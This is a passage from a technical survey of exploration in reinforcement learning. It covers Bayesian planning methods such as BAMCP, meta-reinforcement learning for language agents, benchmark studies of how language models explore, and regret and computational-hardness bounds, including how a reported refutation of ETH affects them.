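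Unlike certainty equivalence, the index gives an action credit for information. But the method counts only what the agent learns about the first step of an excursion, and only if the agent returns to use that knowledge. In the lever example, the agent already knows where the first step leads. It also expects to stay in the room once there, because pulling levers looks worth 5.0 and walking back only 3.65. Since the agent expects no return, the method assigns no value to learning, and the agent stays at home even when there are unlimited levers. Duff and Barto reported no experiments. They hoped that a rough estimate of the value of information would be enough to avoid the worst failures of certainty equivalence.

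### Looking ahead through possible beliefs

Wang and colleagues searched the belief states directly. They started from sparse sampling but used *Thompson sampling* to decide where to extend the tree. At each belief state, the planner draws one possible environment at random from the belief and follows the action that would be best in it, so most of the search effort goes to actions that might be optimal. At the edge of the tree, the planner assumes that the agent will stop learning and repeat whichever action looks best.

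In tests with five coins and up to 20 rounds, searches that looked ahead generally earned more reward than rules that didn't, but the new method had little advantage over ordinary sparse sampling. Its advantage was much larger when the actions formed a continuous range and nearby actions had similar rewards, because ordinary sparse sampling can't try every action in such a range. A simpler search that followed separate simulated paths did nearly as well as the new method in those tests.

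In all these problems, planning is easy once the agent knows the rewards. Wang and colleagues say the main drawback of the approach is that it has to solve new planning problems repeatedly. Their trees were also shallow, with the same number of nodes as a sparse-sampling tree one or two levels deep. A tree of depth two ends in the corridor, before the first lever.

### Sampling one world at a time

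A deeper search can become very slow if the planner has to apply Bayes' rule at every step of thousands of simulations, especially when learning about one place also changes the agent's beliefs about others. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, avoid these updates with an algorithm called BAMCP, which applies the tree search method UCT to the Bayes-adaptive MDP. At the start of each simulation, BAMCP draws one complete environment from the agent's current belief and uses it until the simulation ends.

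This method accounts for learning even though nothing updates the belief inside the tree. Suppose the planner draws the coin's bias from the uniform prior for each simulation and then simulates one flip. Simulations with a high bias land heads more often, so they make up more of the simulations that reach the "heads" branch. The average bias in that branch is 2/3, exactly what Bayes' rule gives after one heads. Guez and colleagues proved that this agreement with Bayes' rule holds for every branch in the tree.

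Two further changes made the search faster. The planner samples only the parts of the environment that a simulation visits, which made it 35 times as fast in a maze with 264 states. It also learns from the agent's real experience how to continue a simulation beyond the edge of the search tree. With enough simulations, BAMCP's estimated values come as close as desired to those of the optimal policy.

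The table gives the average total reward in four standard tests, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step. BFS3 is another tree search, SBOSS combines several sampled environments into one optimistic model, and BEB uses an exploration bonus.

| Method | Double loop | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
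| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 184.6 |

The methods perform similarly on the double loop, which has only nine states, but differ widely on the larger problems. BEB needed a different bonus for each problem, and more planning time didn't help it. SBOSS got worse with more samples because its combined model became too optimistic. BAMCP improved with more planning time and used the same exploration constant throughout.

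Guez and colleagues also tested BAMCP on a grid with infinitely many squares, where the chance of a reward in each square depends on its row and its column. Finding a reward in one square is therefore evidence about every other square in that row and column. BAMCP could plan here because each simulation visits only a few squares. The agent collected less reward when its prior had rows and columns swapped. More computation doesn't correct a bad prior, because even an optimal plan is optimal only relative to the prior.

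BAMCP was checked against the Gittins index on a choice between a coin and a sure payment of 0.5. It needed many simulations to choose correctly in the closest cases, such as a coin with 16 heads and 18 tails at a discount factor of 0.95. There the better choice is worth 10.088 and the other 10.084, so a mistake loses only 0.004.

The lever room is harder for it. Random pulls pay 0.5 on average, so early simulations make the trip look worth about 3.65, and UCT mostly stays at home. The trip looks good only after the search has learned, within its simulations, to keep a good lever and leave a bad one. UCT also tries every action in a state before it repeats any, so with 10,000 levers it would need 10,000 visits to a state before it repeated a lever there. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that UCT can be misled for a long time, as it was in the corridor with exits. Later work has extended the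 approach to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. One example, *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that BAMCP's own successes were in problems with discrete states and actions.

### Charging for the planning

These methods treat planning time as a limit that somebody else sets. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, instead make it part of the decision. Their *meta-BAMDP* has a state with two kinds of belief. One is the agent's belief $b$ about the environment. The other, $g$, is the part of the tree of possible futures that the agent has already worked out. In each state, the agent can take the real action that looks best given $g$, or it can add one more node to the tree and lose $c$:

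$$V(b,g)=\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r+V(b',g)\big],\ \max_k V(b,g_k)-c\Big\}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward from the real action, and $g_k$ is the tree after the agent adds node $k$. At the edge of the tree, the agent assumes it will pick the option that looks best and stick with it.

With two rounds left and a sure payment of 0.55, flipping the coin first is worth about 0.008 more than taking the payment twice. An agent that hasn't planned ahead takes the payment because the coin looks worse. Working out what it would do after heads and after tails leads it to flip instead, but this planning is worthwhile only if the penalty $c$ is below 0.008. If $c$ is slightly larger, the greedy choice is right for this agent, even though an agent with no computation penalty would explore.

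Godara and Alemán proved two results for coin-like bandits. The first is that, under the optimal policy, the agent computes only when the computation changes its next action. Otherwise, it should act first and compute afterwards, when it knows which possible future has happened. The second is that further planning never lowers an option's estimated value, so the agent can stop planning as soon as the leading option's current estimate is at least as high as the true optimal value of each alternative.

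This problem is even harder than the Bayes-adaptive MDP, because the number of partial trees can grow exponentially with the number of belief states. With two coins, Godara and Alemán could solve it by brute force for only two rounds, and their theorems extended this to six. For longer tasks, they limited how much the agent could plan at each step. The policy stayed the same when they loosened this limit within the range they could test.

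Their stopping test also requires the solution to the original problem, which a limited agent doesn't have. The model can be used to judge behaviour, but it doesn't help an agent save computation. Godara and Alemán use it to explain human behaviour. As the penalty on computation rises, the model's agents explore uncertain options less and repeat their choices more, as people do in experiments under time pressure or with other demands on their memory. The model assumes that the world doesn't change while an agent thinks, so it leaves out the effects of delay, which matter for a robot.

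### Training an agent to explore

A designer can also avoid explicit planning by training an agent on many different tasks. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, which two groups introduced for neural networks in 2016, each training task is a new environment drawn at random. The agent's actions can depend on everything it has seen in that environment so far, and it is trained to maximize its total reward over the whole interaction. This is the same objective as in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, with the distribution of training tasks as the prior. But the agent doesn't search through its future beliefs when it acts, because training has already shaped its response to each history.

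*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model gets up to three attempts at each task and writes a reflection after each failure. Success on the next attempt counts 0.6 times as much as success on the current one.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task, and success on the second is discounted by a factor of 0.6. Using a familiar approach that succeeds 20 per cent of the time for both attempts is worth $0.2+0.8\cdot0.6\cdot0.2=0.296$. An exploratory first attempt that always fails, but raises the chance of success on the second to 60 per cent, is worth $0.6\cdot0.6=0.36$. Ordinary training scores each attempt separately, so the exploratory attempt gets 0 and the familiar one gets 0.2. In the experiments, training across attempts raised success rates over ordinary reinforcement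 learning by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop.

A harder test is whether the agent has learned to explore in general or only in the games it practised. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on two others, a maze and the code-guessing game Mastermind. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on its third attempt.

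| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| Training across attempts | 55% | 59% |

A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a far stronger model in general. The model trained across attempts kept improving from one attempt to the next, while the ordinarily trained one levelled off or got worse. Its advantage did not come mainly from visiting more states. After a failed first attempt, it reached 4.7 new states on average, compared with 4.1 for the ordinarily trained model and 1.6 for the untrained one.

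Lin and colleagues trained on only five games and allowed three short attempts, partly because the whole history had to fit into the model's input. Each attempt started from a fresh copy of the same task, so a failed attempt couldn't damage the next one. Training also has its own exploration problem, because agents can't learn from rewards to walk down the corridor to the levers if none of them ever happens to do it during training.

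### How well language models explore

Most language models have had no such training, but people already use them as agents in unfamiliar environments. Bandit problems are a convenient test because the best policy is known. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models rarely explored robustly. Later studies found that models explored better with support from a standard bandit algorithm or after fine-tuning.

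*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two arms that each gave a reward 25 per cent of the time, and on a pair that gave rewards 75 and 25 per cent of the time. The models explored too little in both cases. Raising the randomness of their output made their choices look more varied but did not change the underlying strategy. The names of the arms also affect exploration, although they are not part of the mathematical problem. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that informative names make models explore less, which improves their results when the names fit the rewards and severely harms them when the names mislead. In Bayesian terms, the names give the model a strong prior that may be wrong.

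A task with something like a corridor shows the problem more clearly. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) let models search a tree with hidden rewards. Some branches start well and then hardly improve, while the best ones start badly and rise steadily. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a reward worth 58 per cent of the maximum on average. A few lines of code that chose nodes at random, favouring those below high rewards, averaged 94 per cent. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77 per cent and the code 97 per cent. The models tended to follow one branch to its end, however poor it was. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved their results, although the paper proves that splitting can't help an agent that already searches optimally.

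Longer reasoning helps less with planning over beliefs than one might expect. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four buttons, one of which lit up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Players could press 2 to 15 times, then had to name the odd button. Presses earned nothing, so the researchers could separate poor choices of what to press from poor use of the results. The optimal policy, computed exactly by planning over beliefs, succeeded 67.8 per cent of the time. People succeeded about 61 per cent of the time, roughly level with the best models.

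Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misusing evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but it reduced their losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did. But every model was worse than people at choosing evidence, even though, in the case the researchers examined, the models wrote more reasoning about each press than about the final answer.

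More recent models don't all err in the same direction. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a laboratory that can make 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidate proteins. Each time, the agent can measure a new candidate or one it has already tried. The table shows results on an artificial set of candidates, where the best is worth 8.76 and the starting one 6.87. The simple rule re-tests the current best candidate a fixed number of times and otherwise tries small changes to it.

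| Agent | Share of re-tests | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 |

Models that re-tested too much missed better candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro found good candidates but often picked the wrong one because of a single lucky reading. On one set of real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Giving models a summary of past readings hardly changed how often they re-tested, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it, so they seem to have re-tested because they failed to generate new candidates. GPT-6.1 Sol did somewhat better than the simple rule on the protein data (6.36 against 6.09), although the difference is uncertain.

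Karim and Keon gave the models no tools and no memory beyond a record of past orders and readings. Such limits can affect performance, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark puts an agent into a video game without telling it the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it needs with the number needed by people new to the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51 per cent in March 2026 to 7.78 per cent in July, reached by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then showed that the same model scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress older material.

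By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in a setup that let it keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a special adapter from its provider. In July, Zeng and colleagues had already reached 99 per cent on the public games by making the planning explicit again. Their system has Claude models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves.

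## Exploration guarantees and their computational cost

An agent that could solve the Bayes-adaptive MDP would explore optimally on average over its prior, but this takes too much computation in all but tiny problems. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms that may waste more steps than a perfect planner would, but with a proven limit on the waste. The computation is also manageable when the environment has few enough states to list. In larger environments, learning may require only a modest amount of data but an infeasible amount of computation.

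### A combination lock

Imagine a lock with 20 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the first. The only reward comes after 20 consecutive correct choices. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million tries ($2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$) and needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the reward.

An agent that remembers what each action did and plans routes to actions it hasn't tried needs at most 21 tries. Each failed try reveals one of the 20 wrong actions, which the agent then avoids. A try that fails at the $k$th choice takes $k$ steps, so the failures take at most $1+2+\dots+20=210$ steps. The successful try takes 20 more, for a total of at most 230. With 40 choices, the total is at most 860 steps, whereas the random agent needs about a trillion tries.

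The agent saves this much only because a wrong action in the lock leads back to a state it has visited before and recognises. Memory doesn't help in the earlier tree of forty left-or-right choices, where every wrong turn leads to a branch the agent has never seen.

### Optimism about untried actions

R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, extends this strategy to environments with random outcomes. It relies on *optimism*, meaning the agent treats anything it hasn't tried often enough as if it were as good as possible.

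1. The agent labels every combination of a state and an action "unknown" until it has tried that action there $m$ times.
2. It builds a model of the environment. For known combinations, the model uses the observed frequencies and average rewards. Unknown ones lead to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward for ever.
3. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it.
4. When another combination becomes known, it updates the model and plans again.

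In the lock, $m$ can be 1 because nothing is random. When outcomes are random, a standard bound guarantees an estimate of a probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence after 185 tries, and to within 0.01 after about 18,400. Small errors add up along a plan, so longer plans need more accurate estimates.

If the current plan is unlikely to reach an unknown action soon, it stays where the model is accurate. The plan is then nearly optimal, because the model never makes the best real policy look much worse than it is. If the plan is likely to reach an unknown action, the agent will soon try one, which can happen at most $mSA$ times with $S$ states and $A$ actions. This limits the number of steps on which the agent does badly. Computing each plan means solving an ordinary MDP, which takes polynomial time, and the agent needs at most $SA$ new plans.

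The guarantee allows some poor decisions. In the earlier example of the room with a single lever, the agent should stay where it is. R-MAX treats the untried lever as if it gave a reward of 1 in every step. The trip's estimated value is then $0.729\times10=7.29$, compared with 5.0 for staying, so the agent goes to the lever.

### Confidence ranges and UCRL2

R-MAX ignores its data on an action until the $m$th try, then treats its estimates as exact. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2, which replaces this sudden change with ranges around the estimates that narrow gradually. UCRL2 repeats three steps.

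1. From its counts so far, the agent computes a range of plausible values for every reward and every transition probability.
2. Among all the MDPs within these ranges, it finds the one that allows the highest average reward, along with the policy that earns it.
3. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. Then it starts again.

The second step covers infinitely many MDPs, but a planner can handle them all at once. When it evaluates an action, it shifts as much probability as the ranges allow towards the most valuable next state. If an action has led to that state 6 times out of 10 and the range extends 0.2 in each direction, the planner uses 0.8 as the probability of reaching it.

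The third step saves computation. With 100 states and 4 actions, each of the 400 state-action counts can double only about 22 times in four million steps, so the agent plans fewer than 10,000 times.

If the real MDP lies within the ranges, the optimistic plan's predicted return is at least as high as the return of the best policy in the real MDP. If the plan earns less than predicted, it must have relied on an estimate that was too favourable, and following the plan produces data that correct that estimate.

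Jaksch and colleagues measured regret against the policy with the highest average reward, and proved that after $T$ steps it is at most of order

$$DS\sqrt{AT},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions in each state. $D$ is the *diameter* of the MDP, the smallest number such that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average if it uses the right policy. The agent doesn't need to know $D$. Since regret grows with $\sqrt T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

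They also proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. For any learning algorithm, however much it computes, some MDP of the given size causes at least this much regret. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) came closer to this lower bound by using ranges that take the observed variance into account. Its bound is $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

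If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent's regret grows by at most about 1 per step, so a bound above $T$ on its regret after $T$ steps is uninformative. The table shows how large $T$ must be before each bound falls below it when $D=10$, $S=100$ and $A=4$.

| Result | Order of regret | Steps before it falls below $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2, original bound | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | 4,000,000 |
| Improved bound, with $\Gamma=5$ | $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$ | 20,000 |
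| Lower bound for any algorithm | $\sqrt{DSAT}$ | 4,000 |

These figures leave out the constants, which are large. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives UCRL2's average loss per step as at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{\frac{A\log(T/\delta)}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, this falls below 1 only after about 130 billion steps. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) finally matches the lower bound, up to logarithms, but for an MDP of this size the proof applies only after more than $10^{60}$ steps.

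All these bounds describe the worst case, and an algorithm may learn a particular environment much faster. They are more useful for showing how difficulty grows with each quantity than for predicting how long a given agent will take to learn.

### Acting on a sampled world

*Posterior sampling*, which Malcolm Strens proposed for reinforcement learning in 2000, replaces the most favourable plausible world with a random one. The agent draws a complete MDP from its current belief, computes the best policy for it, follows that policy for an episode, then updates its belief and draws again. BAMCP also draws complete MDPs, but does so for each of the thousands of simulations it runs before every action. Posterior sampling draws and solves only one MDP per episode.

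The agent has to follow each policy long enough to reach distant states. Suppose a reward lies ten steps away, either to the left or to the right with equal probability. An agent that samples one of these possibilities and sticks with it reaches one end in ten steps. If it samples again at every step, it wanders back and forth and takes 100 steps on average to reach either end.

Given what the agent has seen, the sampled world has the same probability distribution as the real one. The value of the agent's policy in the sampled world therefore equals, on average, the value of the best policy in the real world. The agent loses reward only to the extent that its policy does worse in the real world than in the sampled one, and this difference shrinks as the agent's belief becomes more precise. The argument averages over the prior, so it gives no guarantee if the prior is wrong.

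Agents that use posterior sampling or optimism don't seek information that is useful only for later decisions. In the earlier example of the treasure and the map, the treasure is in a particular box in every world the agent might sample, so the best plan in that world is to open that box directly. An optimistic agent plans for the most favourable world and makes the same choice. Neither agent ever opens the box with the map, although that is the best first move.

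### States that the agent can list and return to

For the lock, R-MAX and UCRL2, the agent must be able to keep a separate record for every state and recover from mistakes. Some guarantees assume that the environment resets after each episode. UCRL2 works without resets but requires a finite diameter, which, as *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, means that the agent can reach every state from every other. If even one state has no way back to the others, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

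The diameter is also infinite if the agent's list of states includes one it can never reach. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step inside a room and 1/2 outside, and the room's door opens with probability $\varepsilon$ at each push. Getting in takes $1/\varepsilon$ pushes on average. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, every push is wasted, but no number of failures can rule out a door that opens once in a billion pushes. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses a similar example to show that an efficient learner without prior knowledge cannot keep its regret logarithmic when the diameter may be infinite.

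The requirement to list every state excludes most realistic problems. A camera with 100 by 100 black-and-white pixels can produce $2^{10{,}000}$ images, so an agent that treats each image as a state may never see the same state twice. R-MAX would continue to classify almost every state as unknown, however long it ran.

An agent in such an environment has to generalise. A common approach describes each action in each state by a list of $d$ numbers, called features, such as the distance to a wall or the charge left in a battery. In a *linear MDP*, the expected rewards and transition probabilities are all weighted sums of these features, with weights that the agent has to learn. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an optimistic algorithm for this case, which fits values by linear regression and adds the bonus

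$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature list of the action under consideration, the matrix $\Lambda$ summarises the features of all actions tried so far, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. If every state-action pair had its own feature, the bonus after $n$ tries would be about $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$. With shared features, trying an action in one state also reduces the bonus in similar states. The data and computation the agent needs then grow with $d$ instead of the number of states.

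### When few samples suffice but computation doesn't

Few environments have transition probabilities of this form. A weaker assumption is that only the optimal values, $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$, are linear in the features. $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it can expect if it first takes action $a$. Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under this assumption, a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough to find a good policy, regardless of the number of states.

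*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that, unless NP equals RP, no randomised algorithm can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time when all that is known is that the optimal value functions are linear in given features. This holds even when the agent has only two actions and each action, taken from a given state, always leads to the same next state. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it never wrongly answers "yes" and wrongly answers "no" at most half the time. Most computer scientists believe that RP is smaller than NP.

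The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into an environment. Each state assigns true or false to each of the formula's $v$ variables. The agent sees a condition that the assignment violates, and must flip one of the three variables in it. If the formula has a solution, at least one of these flips brings the agent closer to it, because the solution must differ from the current assignment on at least one of the three. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of time, it gets a reward of 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise nothing.

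The optimal values can be linear while still concealing the solution. If $w_i$ is 1 when variable $i$ is true and −1 when it is false, and $w^*$ is the solution, then the number of variables with the wrong value is

$$\tfrac12\Big(v-\sum_i w_iw^*_i\Big).$$

This is linear in the assignment, but its weights are the solution the agent is looking for. The optimal value is a more complicated function of the distance to the solution, so the features also include products of several variables.

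An agent with unlimited computation could work out the solution from the formula's conditions with hardly any trial and error. A polynomial-time agent receives only zero rewards until it solves the formula, so finding a good policy is as hard as 3-SAT. Kane and colleagues start from formulas with at most one solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1985 that this restriction doesn't make the problem easy.

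These problems are hard only when the rewards are noisy. If the final reward were a fixed number that depended on the distance to the solution, the agent could tell how far away it was from a single failed attempt. With deterministic rewards, an agent can solve any problem of this kind in time proportional to $d$ times the length of an episode, $H$. With noisy rewards, if a reward of 1 appears with a probability of one in a trillion, an agent that makes a million attempts will almost certainly never receive it.

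Two further lower bounds used a stronger assumption, the randomised *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). It states that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT. Under this hypothesis, the 2022 paper proved that the learning time grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, at a rate of about $d^{\log d/\log\log d}$. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, then raised the bound to roughly

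$$\exp\big(\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/4})\big).$$

This required making the final reward exponentially small, so that even a very long series of attempts would reveal nothing. A simple exponential reward would have broken the linearity of the values, so the construction divided the search into rounds, used polynomials that approximate an exponential within each round, and forced the agent to flip variables so that the reward would actually shrink.

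Some problems with linear values are hard because they require so much data. If only $V^*$ or only $Q^*$ is linear and the agent has many actions, the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially, regardless of any assumption about computation.

### Exploring can be harder than predicting

Problems that are intractable in the worst case can still be solvable in practice. Training a neural network to make predictions, for example, is believed to be intractable in the worst case, yet people routinely do it successfully. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi therefore ask in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) whether reinforcement learning would still be hard for an agent that was good at prediction.

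In a *block MDP*, the agent sees complex observations that come from a small number of hidden states. A robot might receive millions of different camera images from only ten rooms. Each image belongs to exactly one room, but the agent doesn't know the function that maps images to rooms, only that it belongs to some set $\Phi$. The number of samples the agent needs grows polynomially with $\log|\Phi|$, but the running time of the known general algorithms grows with $|\Phi|$ itself. If describing a function takes 1,000 bits, $\log_2|\Phi|$ is about 1,000 and $|\Phi|$ is about $10^{301}$.

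A two-step example illustrates the main theorem. The hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can keep it or flip it, and wants to be in state 0 at the end, so it has to recognise the state it starts in. Each observation contains a random string of bits $u$ and one further bit, which is the sum of three parts, with 1 + 1 counting as 0:

- the parity of the bits of $u$ that a secret key selects, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1;
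- the hidden state;
- a noise bit, which is 1 with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$.

The observation also contains an encrypted copy of the hidden state, which anyone with the key could read.

A program that learns to predict gets labels. If a label gives the hidden state, the program can subtract it and obtain the parity with one dose of noise. With $\delta=0.01$, the resulting bit is correct 51 per cent of the time. An exploring agent has no labels. It can cancel the unknown state only by adding the two observations from the same episode, which also adds their noise, so the result is correct with probability

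$$\tfrac12+2\delta^2,$$

or 50.02 per cent of the time. Recovering the key from such data is a problem known as *learning parities with noise*. Golowich and colleagues assume that, at very high noise levels, the time it takes grows faster than any power of $1/\delta$. For suitable values of $\delta$, exploring then takes longer than predicting.

Random actions visit both states reasonably often in this small example, so the full proof uses longer episodes. For any chosen power, it gives a family of block MDPs in which learning to reach every hidden state takes longer than prediction by at least that power of the problem's size.

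In a second theorem, the agent's calls to a prediction subroutine don't count toward its running time. The agent still needs exponential time to find a rewarding policy in some block MDPs, unless the subroutine is exponentially accurate. The theorem assumes that *pseudorandom permutations* exist. These are ways of scrambling data that no program can distinguish from random scrambling without a very large amount of time. In the environments used for the proof, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the agent can't create useful labels for the subroutine by comparing what different actions lead to.

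Prediction is enough in some easier cases. If someone supplies data that cover the environment well, the agent doesn't have to explore. If each episode lasts one step, random actions provide good coverage. If actions have deterministic effects, the agent can explore with fixed sequences of actions and use prediction to discard any sequence that leads to the same place as another.

Many algorithms for large environments are *oracle-efficient*, meaning that they run quickly if a subroutine, called an oracle, solves certain optimisation problems for them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that an oracle should be reasonably easy to approximate in practice and fast to solve in simple cases. Golowich and colleagues object that almost every new algorithm for block MDPs assumes a different set of oracles, which makes the algorithms hard to compare. Their second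 theorem shows that an oracle for ordinary prediction alone is too weak to serve as a common standard.

### What the refutation of ETH changes

The 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 needs about

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for $n$ variables, according to Computational Complexity. This is less than $2^{cn}$ for every fixed $c>0$ once $n$ is large enough, so ETH is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it independently. Both algorithms are deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is a randomised one that makes no use of chance, so the randomised hypothesis is false too. The lower bounds that assumed it have lost their support, but the others still stand.

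| Lower bound | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues, 2022: no polynomial-time learner | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022: time of about $d^{\log d/\log\log d}$ | Randomised ETH | Support lost |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023: time exponential in $\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/4})$ | Randomised ETH | Support lost |
| Golowich and colleagues: exploring harder than predicting | Learning parities with very high noise is hard | Stands |
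| Golowich and colleagues: prediction subroutine not enough | Pseudorandom permutations with sub-exponential hardness | Stands |

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) also uses the randomised version of ETH, so any of its results that depend on that hypothesis need a new basis. The NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness results for bandits and for planning over beliefs do not rely on ETH.

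A bound may still be true after the assumption behind it fails. The constructions by Kane and colleagues remain valid, so a fast learner for their environments would still yield a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The 2022 bound of $d^{\log d/\log\log d}$ fails only if a randomised algorithm can solve formulas with at most one solution in $2^{O(v/\log v)}$ steps. OpenAI's algorithm is slower than that, because $\log v$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log v}$. One could restore the bound by assuming that no randomised algorithm solves these formulas in $2^{O(v/\log v)}$ steps.

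The 2023 bound needs a different replacement assumption. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch suggests assuming that, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^c}$ steps. If this also holds for randomised algorithms, the 2023 construction gives a learning time of roughly $\exp(d^{c/4})$ when $H$ is comparable to $d$. For $c=1/2$, the exponent is $d^{1/8}$ instead of $d^{1/4}$, so the bound is weaker but still grows faster than any polynomial.

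The refutation doesn't help an agent in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical 3-SAT programs use.

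### Efficient exploration with stronger assumptions

Two algorithms from 2026 explore large environments with polynomial amounts of both data and computation. Both require every action to have a deterministic effect, although rewards and starting states may be random. The environments that Kane and colleagues constructed also have deterministic effects and random rewards, so the difference comes from the algorithms' stronger assumption about the features.

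*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes that the values of every policy, not just the best one, are linear in the features. Earlier methods either required intractable computations or relied on a simulator that could return the agent to the same state repeatedly. An agent without such a simulator may never see the same state twice in a large environment with random starting states.

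Much like R-MAX, the algorithm divides actions into those that its data cover and those that they don't, but it determines coverage by features. An action counts as covered if earlier tries with similar features allow an accurate estimate of its value.

1. If the data cover every action in the current state, it takes the one with the highest estimated value. Otherwise, it takes an action that they don't cover.
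2. At the end of the episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action.
3. It records only that action, together with the total reward from that step onwards.

After the recorded action, the agent passed only through states where the data covered every action. The algorithm freezes its policy in those states, so the recorded reward remains a valid sample of what its current policy earns. Without freezing, later policy changes would make old data misleading, and the agent would have to collect them again.

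After $T$ episodes of length $H$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d^2H^6T}$. With $d=10$ features and episodes of $H=10$ steps, this bound is vacuous for the first million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. However, it doesn't depend on the number of states, so it is the same for a thousand states as for $2^{10{,}000}$.

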